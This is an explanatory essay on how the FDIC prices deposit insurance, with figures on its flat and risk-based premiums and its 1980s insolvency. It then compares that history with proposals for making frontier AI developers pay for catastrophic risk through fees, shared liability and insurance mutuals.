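# Risk-based deposit insurance premiums at the FDIC as a precedent for pricing AI risk

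## How the FDIC charges banks for deposit insurance

Deposit insurance is a promise that people with money in a bank will get it back, up to a limit, if the bank fails. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), an agency Congress created in 1933, insures up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per ownership category (a joint account counts separately from an individual one). Someone with $400,000 in her own name at one bank therefore has $150,000 uninsured, which she could insure by moving it to a second bank. *Deposit Insurance*, a primer from the think tank American Action Forum, says the limit leaves large depositors, who have the means to check whether a bank is sound, a reason to do so.

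Deposit insurance exists because of bank runs. A bank lends out most of its deposits, often for years, and keeps little cash. It pays withdrawals in the order people request them, so a depositor who merely suspects trouble does best to withdraw at once. If enough depositors do this, even a sound bank runs out of cash. Insured depositors have no such reason to hurry.

More than 9,000 American banks failed in the four years before deposit insurance took effect on January 1, 1934, according to the FDIC's *A Brief History of Deposit Insurance in the United States* (1998). Nine failed in 1934. Insurance was probably not the only reason for the drop, since some 4,000 banks that closed in early 1933 never reopened, and the FDIC spent the last months of that year examining nearly 8,000 others. President Franklin Roosevelt had at first opposed deposit insurance because he thought it would cost too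 much. He also objected that it would make well-run banks subsidize badly run ones, and that objection has persisted.

Banks pay for deposit insurance in advance, before any bank fails. The alternative is to charge the surviving banks after a failure. Ellis (2013), who directed the FDIC's research division when she wrote *Deposit Insurance Funding*, argues against waiting because the banks that caused the loss would not pay for it, and because an insurer without money on hand tends to delay closing failed banks. She concedes that paying in advance also has a drawback, since banks cannot lend the money they have paid into the insurer's fund.

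### Rate times base

A bank's premium, which the FDIC calls an assessment, is the premium rate multiplied by the premium base. The rate is quoted in basis points, and one basis point is a hundredth of a percent, or one cent per $100. Until 2011 the base was roughly a bank's domestic deposits. A bank with $1 billion of assessable deposits would have owed very different amounts under three rates the FDIC has charged.

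| Annual rate | Who paid it | Premium on $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 basis points | every bank, from the FDIC's start (before later rebates) | $830,000 |
| 23 basis points | the safest group of banks, 1993–1995 | $2.3 million |
| 0 basis points | most banks, for about ten years up to 2006 | nothing |

The rates come from *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020), a study by the agency's own staff. A very safe bank could have paid all three without changing how it did business, because a bank's rate depends on two decisions. One is how much the FDIC needs to collect from banks as a whole, which depends on the state of its fund and on what Congress allows. The other is how much more a risky bank should pay than a safe one. Before 1993, every bank paid the same rate, so the FDIC did not make this second decision.

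Today's premiums reflect both decisions. According to the Kansas City Fed, established community banks face initial rates of 5 to 32 basis points, under a formula that combines financial data with examiners' ratings. On a base of $1 billion, that comes to between $500,000 and $3.2 million a year. The base has also changed. It is now total assets minus tangible equity, or roughly the assets a bank has funded with deposits and other borrowing.

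### The fund and the reserve ratio

Premiums go into the Deposit Insurance Fund, which the FDIC created in 2006 by merging separate funds for banks and thrifts (savings institutions that mostly make home loans). In the last quarter of 2025, the fund took in $3.0 billion in premiums and earned $1.2 billion in interest, according to the FDIC. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the fund held $161.1 billion by mid-2026.

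The usual measure of the fund's size relative to its obligations is the reserve ratio, which is the fund's balance divided by estimated insured deposits. The FDIC put it at 1.48 percent in August 2026, above the legal minimum of 1.35 percent. The FDIC must also set an official target, called the designated reserve ratio, which is 2 percent under its *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026*.

The ratio of an insurance fund to the deposits it insures can fall because the fund shrinks or because insured deposits grow. Suppose a fund holds $12.5 billion against $1,000 billion of insured deposits, a ratio of 1.25 percent. Over the next year, no bank fails and the fund's balance stays the same, but insured deposits grow to $1,100 billion. The ratio falls to about 1.14 percent. To keep it at 1.25 percent, someone would have had to pay another $1.25 billion into the fund.

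Something close to this happened between 1996 and 2006, when the law stopped the FDIC from charging most banks. The ratio slipped from 1.33 to 1.21 percent because the fund grew more slowly than insured deposits, according to *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter in the FDIC's history of the 2008 crisis. In 2020, pandemic stimulus money increased deposits so much that the ratio dropped below its legal minimum, the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, explained in remarks covered by Traders Union's *FDIC outlines bank resolution overhaul and assessment cuts*. The agency responded by proposing higher premiums, which *Insurance Pricing Distortions and Moral Hazard*, an economics paper on how banks respond to premiums, mentions in passing.

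The reserve ratio also rises when insured deposits shrink. In the second quarter of 2026, uninsured deposits rose by $317.4 billion while total domestic deposits rose by only $142.7 billion, so insured deposits must have fallen. Part of that quarter's improvement in the ratio therefore came from this decline rather than from premiums.

The ratio also roughly indicates what a failure would cost. The FDIC often sells a failed bank, including its deposits, to a healthy one. Because such a sale protects every depositor, insured deposits understate what the FDIC effectively covers, according to Money and Banking's *Thoughts on Deposit Insurance*, a commentary by economists.

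### What a fair premium would be

Take two banks with $1 billion of deposits each, and suppose that either would cost the fund $200 million if it failed. The careful bank has a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the adventurous one 0.5 percent. Multiply the chance by the cost and the fund should expect to lose $200,000 a year on the first and $1 million on the second. Those are their actuarially fair premiums, the ones equal to the insurer's expected loss: 2 basis points and 10. (Economists can also value the guarantee as a financial option, but expected loss is enough to see what a flat rate does.)

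If the FDIC charges both banks 6 basis points, each pays $600,000 and the fund collects $1.2 million, which equals its expected losses. But $400,000 of the careful bank's premium goes towards its rival's insurance, which is a cross-subsidy. For this reason, a report chapter drafted mainly by the FDIC around 1990 and carried by Tax Notes warned against taking comfort from a solvent fund. It added that banks that take advantage of the subsidy will grow relative to those that do not, so the average bank gets riskier over time.

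The flat rate also encourages the careful bank to take more risk. Suppose it considers moving into construction loans, which pay more interest but default more often and would make it as risky as its rival. The fund's expected loss would rise by $800,000 a year, but the bank's premium would stay the same. Its insured depositors would have no reason to ask for more interest or leave. The shareholders would keep the profit if the loans did well, but the fund would take much of the loss if the loans made the bank fail. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. With fair premiums, the bank would have to pay the extra $800,000 itself and might decide that the loans were not worth it. The Cleveland Fed's *Alternative Methods for Assessing Risk-Based Deposit-Insurance Premiums* (1986) shows that critics were calling the flat fee unfair and inefficient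 well before Congress dropped it.

Fair premiums are much easier to define than to charge. Nobody can directly observe whether a bank's chance of failing is 0.1 percent or 0.5 percent, and in most years too few banks fail to estimate it by counting failures. Even with better data, the banks that ought to pay the most are often the least able to, and a premium high enough to match the risk could help push a weak bank into failure. Garnett and colleagues describe how the FDIC limited its first risk-based rates for this reason. Safe banks must cover whatever weak banks do not pay, so some cross-subsidy remains.

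For a decade from 1996, the law made premiums tend to be procyclical, falling in good times and rising in bad ones. Ellis explains that a healthy, well-run bank paid nothing while the fund was above its 1.25 percent target. If the fund fell below the target, the FDIC had to restore it within a year or charge at least 23 basis points. A sound bank with $1 billion of deposits could have gone from paying nothing to paying $2.3 million because other banks had failed, most likely in a recession, when its own borrowers were falling behind. Ellis says most bankers would rather pay a steady rate.

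### What the FDIC relies on besides premiums

To charge banks for risk, the FDIC needs a way to assess it. Examiners from federal and state agencies inspect each bank and give it a CAMELS rating, a confidential score from 1 (best) to 5. The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners use judgement to set the overall score, which need not equal the average of the six parts. Garnett and colleagues report that when the FDIC designed its first risk-based premiums, it concluded that examiners knew more about a bank's condition than its published accounts showed. In the third quarter of 2026, only 39 of 4,205 insured institutions were on the agency's Problem Bank List, according to EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized Losses* (2026).

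Capital rules require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital, which is roughly the owners' stake and absorbs losses before the depositors or the insurance fund do. Under thresholds that took effect in 1992, a "well capitalized" bank needed capital of at least 5 percent of its assets and also had to meet two ratios that weight assets by risk. A bank with $1 billion of assets and $50 million of capital just passes the first test. If it writes off $15 million of bad loans, it has $35 million of capital against $985 million of assets, or about 3.6 percent. That is below even the 4 percent most banks needed to be "adequately capitalized." Supervisors' demands get stricter as the ratio drops.

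The last resort is to close the bank. The authority that chartered it normally does this and hands the bank to the FDIC, which pays or transfers the insured deposits and sells what it can. Ellis notes that, in American experience, delay raises the final cost.

State insurance schemes that predate the FDIC offer some evidence that the power to close banks matters. Six states ran insurance schemes for bank notes or deposits between 1829 and 1866. In New York, Vermont and Michigan, the commissioners had to ask a court to stop a bank from operating. In Indiana, a supervisory board could close a bank itself, for mismanagement as well as insolvency, and no bank in the scheme failed in 30 years. The FDIC's history attributes this to the quality of supervision. Indiana's banks also had a strong motive to supervise each other well, because the scheme had no fund and they were directly liable for one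 another's debts. One state's record is not enough to show how much each explanation mattered, but neither involves charging riskier banks more.

The fund is backed by a line of credit at the US Treasury, which Congress raised from $30 billion to $100 billion in 2009. The banking industry has to repay anything the FDIC draws, with interest, through later premiums. A loan gives the FDIC cash to deal with a failed bank over a weekend, but it doesn't increase the fund's net worth because the debt offsets the cash. The FDIC regards the line as cover for unforeseen losses, not as a way to finance expected ones.

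### Two questions about rare losses

Even if every bank pays a fair premium, a deposit insurance fund can run short when many banks fail together. Economists call these correlated losses. Suppose 100 banks like the adventurous one above each pay their fair premium of $1 million a year. If they fail independently, about one fails every two years at a cost of $200 million, and premiums of $100 million a year roughly cover the losses. If instead a property crash causes 20 of them to fail at once about every 40 years, and none fail otherwise, the average loss is still $100 million a year and the fair premium is still $1 million. But the fund now needs $4 billion at once, and if the crash comes in the tenth year, it will have collected only $1 billion. The FDIC's own experimental model of its losses showed a similar pattern, with small losses likely and enormous ones unlikely but possible, and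 Ellis reports that the presence of a few very large banks made the model's results volatile.

The insurer also faces a political question, which is whether it can keep charging when no losses are occurring. In a long quiet period the fund grows, few banks are in trouble, and every bank can point to years of premiums paid without a claim. The insurer has to collect money for the next crisis during these periods, just when the case for cutting premiums sounds most convincing. In June 2026, with the reserve ratio above its legal minimum, the FDIC proposed a cut.

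People who study AI liability ask both questions because some of them want frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to pay for catastrophic risk. Each developer would pay a fee to a public insurer or a share of an industry-wide debt, with the amount scaled to its risk. The losses these researchers have in mind may be unprecedented, could exceed what any one developer can pay, and might come from a flaw that several companies' models share.

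## AI proposals that resemble the FDIC's premiums

The AI proposals start from a limit of ordinary liability law. The prospect of paying damages to people it harms gives a company a reason to be careful, but a company cannot lose more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, illustrates what an AI catastrophe might cost with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

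Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can expect to lose only $1 billion, because it would be bankrupt after the first $100 billion of claims. A $2 billion safeguard that halved the chance would cut the expected harm by $5 billion but the developer's own expected loss by only $500 million, so a developer that considered only its own losses would not buy it. If the disaster then happened, $900 billion of the victims' losses would go uncompensated. Deposit insurance gives a bank's shareholders a similar incentive.

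Private insurance covers little of this gap. OpenAI's coverage reportedly stops at about $300 million, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the think tank CSIS. The paper also reports that more than 60 insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies.

Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examined which developers could pay for a $20 billion loss, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to if investors were still willing to fund them, and several other startups probably could not. Trout, who works for a company that specialises in insuring AI, had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the industry's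 main problem, but concluded in the 2025 paper that other pressures, such as the race for market share, probably do at least as much to discourage caution. The paper's figures date from mid-2025, and the leading startups have grown much larger since, so a $20 billion loss is less of a threat to them now, though a loss on the scale of the pandemic would still bankrupt any of them.

### A fee for every training run

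Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a compulsory federal program that would charge developers before any disaster happens, because the threat of damages cannot deter a disaster that leaves nobody able to pay or to sue. If the disaster were human extinction, even governments could not pay damages.

The program would apply to any developer that trains a model above a threshold of effective compute, which is the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by a government estimate of how efficient the algorithms are. The developer would pay a fee for each run that depends on its effective compute. In return, the government would indemnify the developer for disasters too large for private insurers to cover. For smaller catastrophes, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making developers liable without proof of fault, up to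 a cap, and requiring them to insure that liability privately.

To set the fee, a government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and a regular survey would provide estimates of how likely each one was. Suppose the estimated chance that a model of a certain size would cause a $1 trillion disaster were one in 10,000. As with a bank, the actuarially fair fee would equal the expected loss, which in this case is $100 million.

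The respondents would include independent experts and the developers themselves. Rewarding them for accuracy in the usual way would not work, because a one-in-10,000 disaster will almost never happen in time to show who was right. Trout instead uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an estimate and predicts how the others will answer. An estimate earns a bonus if it is more common than respondents predicted. For example, if they expected 10 percent to answer "one in 1,000" and 20 percent did, that answer would earn a bonus. The method favours honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, and so expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common it is. This works only if respondents believe that most of the others are answering honestly.

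Developers have a reason to give low estimates, since these would lower their fees. Trout suggests making the survey payments large enough to outweigh this incentive, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Under the second approach, a developer's answers would affect only its rivals' fees, which it might want to raise. Trout would rely on independent experts to outnumber the developers, and would fine anyone who colluded.

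The FDIC sends in examiners to assess banks' risk, but Trout argues that a government agency would struggle to find out what well-resourced AI companies know, and that a survey would be cheaper than inspections. A developer could also report how dangerous it thought a system was without revealing how the system worked.

Trout wants fees that respond to risk partly because of how the US government charged nuclear plants for indemnifying them. It multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount, so an operator that trained its staff better or maintained its reactor more carefully paid the same as before. The only precaution the fee could have encouraged was designing a less powerful plant.

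A fee based on effective compute could have the same weakness. In Trout's sample survey question, respondents estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute. Two developers planning equally large runs would get the same estimate, even if one had much better safeguards. Trout mentions individualized fees and expects developers to learn from the survey which risks to reduce. For that to work, the survey would have to cover particular developers, and respondents would need to know a good deal about what each one does in private.

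Trout would spend the fees on public programs, above all safety research, rather than build up a fund to pay for losses, as the FDIC does with bank premiums. The government would therefore have to find the money for a disaster elsewhere. Developers would choose which research projects to support, and the government would add to their contributions under a formula that favours projects with many backers. Under the standard version of the formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, but it would add nothing to $4 million from a single developer. Trout acknowledges that the fee can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax on an activity for the harm it does to others.

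Trout presents this as an alternative to a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil, who wants courts to award punitive damages for smaller accidents that tend to accompany uninsurable risks. Trout objects that such awards might be unconstitutional and that suitable accidents may be hard to find. Trout also argues that courts' estimates would vary so much that a developer might gain more from spending on lawyers than on safety.

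Trout's indemnity fee resembles a bank's deposit insurance premium because it is compulsory, depends on risk and is paid in advance to a public insurer. Trout's two 2024 papers use nuclear power and federal reinsurance for terrorism as precedents, and neither mentions the FDIC or deposit insurance.

### Rivals who pay after the loss

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania when the article appeared, cites the FDIC, but only for the way its premiums vary with risk. Developers would pay nothing in advance. If one of them caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, all the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, in proportion to their riskiness. A formula would estimate riskiness from inputs such as compute, the number of parameters in a developer's models and revenue from AI products. Friedman likens this to the formulas that the FDIC uses to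 calculate premiums. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter statement of the proposal, makes the same comparison.

The main model is the state insurance guaranty association. When an insurer becomes insolvent, these associations collect money from other insurers to pay its policyholders' claims.

Suppose a developer owes $300 billion in damages and can pay only $100 billion. Three others have to find the remaining $200 billion.

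| Developer | Risk score | Payment | Payment if B's score falls to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | $100 billion | $125 billion |
| B | 30 | $60 billion | $25 billion |
| C | 20 | $40 billion | $50 billion |

B saves $35 billion by lowering its score, and A and C have to pay that amount instead. Each developer therefore has a reason to look safer than the others. But if all three halved their scores, they would owe the same as before, and they would gain only if their precautions had made a catastrophe less likely.

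Friedman's suggested inputs mostly measure how big a developer is. B could lower its score by training smaller models or selling less, but not by testing its models more thoroughly. Trout's complaint about the nuclear fees applies here too, unless the formula includes a measure of how careful the developer is.

The obvious objection is moral hazard, because a developer might take more risk if its rivals would pay part of the bill. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which the other developers would pay nothing until the responsible one had used up everything it had. Its solvency would work like the deductible on an insurance policy. The threshold also partly answers Ellis's objection that when surviving banks are charged after a failure, the bank responsible does not pay.

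However, Friedman warns that the bankrupt developer might have been close to an important advance in safety, or that a less scrupulous company might buy its assets. The law could instead make its rivals pay once damages passed a fixed sum or a percentage of what the responsible developer could afford, or leave the decision to an official body. Friedman would then limit moral hazard in other ways, such as treating the rivals' money as a loan to the responsible developer or cutting off its access to government grants.

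The exhaustion threshold keeps the scheme from making a developer more reckless, but the developer's own liability gives it no new reason to be careful. A company that would lose everything in a catastrophe today would lose the same under the scheme. Any extra caution has to come from its exposure to other developers' mistakes, which Friedman expects to make developers watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards and outside audits. Friedman also points out that judgment-proofness is itself a form of moral hazard, in which the public bears the cost. Under the scheme, rivals would bear much of that cost, so they would have a reason to object to recklessness. But they could object only to recklessness they knew about, and competing developers keep much of their work secret. Victims or the government would still bear any losses the whole industry could not pay.

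Friedman acknowledges that the scheme also depends on courts finding the first developer liable. If courts rarely did, the other developers would have little to fear. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, is promoting a model bill for strict liability, under which victims of an AI catastrophe would not have to prove negligence. It argues that victims could hardly prove it when the evidence is inside the developers' labs. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, considers liability after the event inadequate by itself and in some respects perverse, and calls for regulation beforehand. One reason for concern is that society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks.

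*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) draws on Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, to design an early-warning system for risks that build up across several AI developers at once.

### Mutuals and federal backstops

Other proposals divide the losses into layers. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to buy private liability insurance. The industry would run a shared pool for recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the most extreme losses. The pool is the layer most like the FDIC's fund, but the government would cover the losses that most resemble a banking crisis.

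A common precedent for such layers is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for US nuclear accidents. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI and introduce it in stages. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, also builds on Price-Anderson and adds a pricing model.

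In the 2025 paper, Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. The law would require the few frontier developers to carry insurance against specific catastrophes, for perhaps $2 billion or more each, and would not let them use a subsidiary that insured only its parent. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars would cost 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit, or $12 million to $20 million for $200 million of cover. Insurers would probably offer no cover much above $500 million. The developers would therefore have a strong reason to form a mutual, and if they did not, the government could force insurers to set up a joint pool.

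A mutual's members would want low premiums, as banks do, but they would also suffer if premiums were too low to cover a loss. Trout argues that an insurer with a lot of its own money at stake would have to work out what to charge before losses occurred. The law would also require the insurer to have a strong credit rating, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best. Trout expects this to help it resist pressure from the AI industry to underprice the risk. The outside rating seems essential to this argument, because the companies that pay a mutual's premiums also own it.

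Nuclear insurance provides some evidence that private insurers can price rare disasters. Trout cites a 1981 study which calculated that nuclear insurers' premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. However, insurers tend to charge extra for uncertainty, so their premiums may have overstated the risk they expected. By contrast, before September 11, 2001, insurers typically included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge.

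Pricing the risk of individual developers would be harder. Citing the record of cyber insurance, the scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could assess a particular AI company's risks well. Trout largely accepts this, but replies that insurers could still refuse cover to developers that neglected specific precautions, and that even a crude premium based on the scale of a company's operations could discourage it from deploying AI too widely. Trout was less forgiving of crude pricing in the nuclear fees a year earlier.

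*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in an explicitly preliminary discussion. Developers would insure one another through a mutual, sharing liabilities that would otherwise bankrupt one of them. The government would absorb losses beyond what the mutual could cover, possibly in return for premiums. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens, could help, but they are expensive and provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market.

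Trout expects the worst moral hazard from national compensation funds that charge a flat rate. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, for example, gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. The FDIC's old flat rate worked the same way. Trout considers a flat-rate fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

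## Flat premiums and the fund's insolvency, 1934–1991

From 1935 to 1989, the law set the same annual premium rate for every insured bank, one-twelfth of 1 percent of deposits, or about 8.3 basis points. Congress had first planned to make banks cover whatever the FDIC lost, but bankers objected and that plan never took effect. To find a fixed rate, FDIC staff studied bank failures from 1865 to 1934. According to the FDIC, covering depositors' losses in that period would have taken about a third of 1 percent of deposits a year. Excluding certain "crisis" years, when losses were unusually high, lowered the figure to one-twelfth of 1 percent. The agency recommended the lower rate, and Congress adopted it.

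The rate was therefore a quarter of what the full record implied, and the excluded years were those when many banks had failed. The FDIC argued that reforms had since made banks safer. It also wanted to protect the earnings of banks that were still rebuilding their capital.

The 1933 law required a uniform rate, as Garnett and colleagues note, but the FDIC's history gives no explicit reason for leaving risk out. Congress may have been following precedent. Its members had introduced 150 deposit insurance bills since 1886, and about three-quarters of them would have raised all or most of the money from charges on total deposits. Charging weak banks more would also have made it harder for them to rebuild their capital, which was the FDIC's main concern in 1934. Congress instead limited risk by banning interest on checking accounts and having regulators cap the interest on savings, so a reckless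 bank could not easily outbid a careful one for deposits.

A flat rate gives the safest members the most reason to leave, and some banks objected to the FDIC's at once. Many mutual savings banks, which belonged to their depositors and had suffered little from runs, thought they were safer than commercial banks and did not want to pay the same rate. Of the 214 that joined at the start of 1934, 169 left that June, though some also doubted that they could legally be members.

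### The 1950 rebate

The fund passed $1 billion in 1946, and many observers thought this would cover almost any emergency. Bankers argued that the premium was too high. Deposits had grown quickly during and after the war, and premiums had grown with them, while low interest rates held down banks' earnings. The FDIC resisted a permanent cut because it feared more bank failures in the 1950s and because banks' capital had not kept up with their growth. As a compromise, a 1950 law gave banks a rebate.

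Each year, the FDIC subtracted its operating expenses and insurance losses from its premium income, kept 40 percent of the remainder, and credited 60 percent to banks. In 1959, for example, banks owed $178.2 million and the FDIC's expenses and losses came to $12.1 million. Banks got back about $99.7 million, 60 percent of the difference, which lowered their effective rate from 8.3 basis points to 3.7. Congress raised the rebate to two-thirds in 1960, and the effective rate stayed between 3.1 and 3.9 basis points until 1980, except in 1974, when it reached 4.4.

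The formula made banks share the FDIC's losses. Under the 60 percent rule, an extra $1 million of losses cut the rebate by $600,000, so effective premiums rose after failures for careful and careless banks alike. Losses stayed low for decades. Fewer than ten insured banks failed in each year from 1943 to 1974, and from 1961 the fund earned more from its investments than from premiums. At the opening of the FDIC's headquarters in 1963, Wright Patman, who chaired the House banking committee, said "I think we should have more bank failures," complaining that regulators had made banks too safe.

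### More coverage for the same premium

The reserve ratio fell over these decades even though the fund kept growing.

| Year | Coverage limit | Effective rate (basis points) | Fund (billions) | Reserve ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | $5,000 | 8.3 | $0.6 | 1.96% |
| 1949 | $5,000 | 8.3 | $1.2 | 1.57% |
| 1950 | $10,000 | 3.7 | $1.2 | 1.36% |
| 1963 | $10,000 | 3.1 | $2.7 | 1.50% |
| 1974 | $40,000 | 4.4 | $6.1 | 1.18% |
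| 1980 | $100,000 | 3.7 | $11.0 | 1.16% |
| 1987 | $100,000 | 8.3 | $18.3 | 1.10% |
| 1990 | $100,000 | 12.0 | $4.0 | 0.21% |
| 1991 | $100,000 | 21.3 | −$7.0 | −0.36% |

One reason was that Congress kept raising the coverage limit. Banks paid premiums on their total domestic deposits, insured or not, so a higher limit increased the FDIC's obligations but not its premium income. The effect on the ratio was modest, however, with a drop from 1.21 to 1.18 percent in 1974, when the limit doubled to $40,000, and from 1.21 to 1.16 percent in 1980, when the limit rose to $100,000.

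Earlier increases in the coverage limit had roughly kept pace with prices. The 1980 increase went much further, to help banks and thrifts keep large deposits that customers were moving elsewhere for higher interest, although the FDIC had reservations about it.

### Why a failing thrift gambles

Thrifts had their own insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation. From 1950 it too charged a flat 8.3 basis points, according to *Bank and Thrift Deposit Insurance Premiums* (Miles and Jackson, 2005). Thrifts made long-term home loans at fixed rates and funded them with deposits that customers could soon withdraw. When interest rates rose sharply after 1979, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. A thrift that earned 7 percent on $1 billion of mortgages and paid 10 percent on a similar amount of deposits would lose about $30 million a year, even if every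 borrower paid on time.

Suppose such losses have left a thrift with $1 billion of assets and $990 million of insured deposits, so its owners have only $10 million left to lose. It can put $100 million of its assets into a property development that is equally likely to be worth $140 million or $40 million. The development is worth $90 million on average, so it is a bad investment.

| Outcome | Owners' stake | Insurer's loss |
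|---|---|---|
| The thrift does not invest | $10 million | nothing |
| The development succeeds | $50 million | nothing |
| The development fails | nothing | $50 million |
| Average if the thrift invests | $25 million | $25 million |

The investment loses $10 million on average, but the owners gain an average of $15 million because the insurer bears $25 million of expected losses. Under a flat rate, the thrift's premium is about $820,000 whether it invests or not. If the owners had $100 million at stake instead of $10 million, they would bear the whole loss and do better to turn the development down.

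A risk-based premium would not easily solve this problem. The fair charge for the extra risk would be $25 million, which a thrift with $10 million of capital cannot pay. At that point the insurer needs the power to forbid the investment or close the thrift.

In 1985, as failures mounted, the thrift insurer added the largest special assessment the law allowed, raising its rate to 20.8 basis points. Sound thrifts paid it along with failing ones, but it raised far too little. The insurer became insolvent (FDIC, *Managing the Crisis*, 2024), and Congress abolished it in 1989. Between 1986 and 1995, the insurer and the agency that took over its work closed 1,043 thrifts with $519 billion of assets. This cost taxpayers about $124 billion and the thrift industry another $29 billion.

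The 1989 law made the FDIC responsible for insuring thrifts, through a separate fund. The fund for banks became the Bank Insurance Fund. The law also let the FDIC charge banks more than 8.3 basis points for the first time since 1935.

### The bank fund runs out

By then the bank fund was also in trouble. From 1982 to 1991, more than 1,400 insured banks failed, including 131 that stayed open only with the FDIC's help. More than 500 were in Texas. The FDIC's losses exceeded $1 billion in each of those years, and in 1988 it ran its first annual deficit since 1934.

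The effective premium rate had already more than doubled, from 3.7 basis points in 1980 to 8.3 in 1984, without a change in the statutory rate, because rebates shrank from 1981 and stopped after 1983. The 1989 law then raised the statutory rate to 12 basis points for 1990 and at least 15 for 1991, and allowed the FDIC to charge up to 32.5. The FDIC charged 19.5 basis points from January 1991 and 23 from July, so banks were paying six times the 1980 effective rate in the year their loan losses peaked.

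Even this was much too little to maintain the fund's reserves. Konstas calculates in *A Moving-Average Formula for Calculating Deposit Insurance Assessments* that the FDIC would have had to charge 49 basis points in 1990 and 62.8 in 1991 to hold the reserve ratio at 1.25 percent, the minimum in the 1989 law. Those premiums would have equaled about 75 and 85 percent of the banking industry's profits in those years.

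At the end of 1991, the Bank Insurance Fund had a deficit of $7.0 billion. Much of the deficit reflected bank failures that the FDIC expected but had not yet happened. The FDIC charged the fund $16.6 billion for insurance losses and related expenses that year, while the banks that failed in 1991 cost about $6.2 billion. Over the next three years, it reversed $12.8 billion of such charges because many of the expected failures never happened.

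Between 1950 and 1983, rebates lowered banks' premiums by a total of about $6.7 billion, nearly as much as the fund's deficit in 1991. If the FDIC had kept that money and earned interest on it, and nothing else had changed, the fund would have stayed above zero in 1991, though a larger fund would not have made any bank more careful.

The FDIC also needed cash, because it pays depositors at once but may take years to sell a failed bank's loans and buildings. It borrowed from the Federal Financing Bank, a government lender, against the money it expected from those sales. The debt was about $10 billion at the end of 1991 and about $15 billion in June 1992, according to *Deposit Insurance Funds*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. The FDIC repaid the debt in full in 1993. As of June 1992, it had borrowed nothing from the Treasury to cover its losses.

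### How much flat pricing explains

The effect of flat premiums is hard to isolate because both federal insurers charged them, leaving no risk-based insurer for comparison. But the flat rate alone cannot explain the FDIC's losses in the 1980s. It had been in place since 1935, and before 1980 annual losses averaged less than half a basis point of insured deposits. From 1980 to 1991 they averaged nearly 16 basis points.

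Interest rates were the first problem for thrifts. An insurer could have charged them more for funding long-term mortgages with short-term deposits, but the law had largely restricted thrifts to home loans, so they would have been paying extra for a risk they had little choice about.

By 1983, Congress had removed most limits on deposit interest and let thrifts make more commercial loans. A thrift close to failure could then attract insured deposits by offering higher interest and put the money into riskier projects.

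Regulators made matters worse by leaving insolvent thrifts open, since owners with nothing left to lose have the strongest reason to gamble. The Treasury Department's *Modernizing the Financial System* (1991) cites a study of thrifts in the early 1980s by James Brickley and Christopher James, which found that estimates assuming prompt closure understated the value of deposit insurance to thrifts.

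Regional slumps hit commercial banks, including slumps in farming in the Midwest, oil and property in the Southwest, and property in the Northeast. The banks that failed had generally made more loans relative to their assets, especially on commercial property, than the banks that survived. Either moral hazard or ordinary overconfidence during a boom would produce this pattern. The failed banks had generally not been short of capital before the slumps, so basing premiums only on capital would not have made them pay more.

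Moral hazard under the flat rate probably increased the losses. But interest rates and regional slumps caused much of the initial damage, and for already insolvent thrifts, prompt closure would have worked better than a higher premium.

### The case for charging by risk

The 1989 law also required the FDIC to study premiums that varied with risk. The agency had been developing proposals since 1983 but had no authority to adopt one. In December 1990 it asked for that authority, so that safe banks would subsidize risky ones less and all banks would have a financial reason to limit risk. Two months later, the Treasury published a chapter nearly identical to parts of the study.

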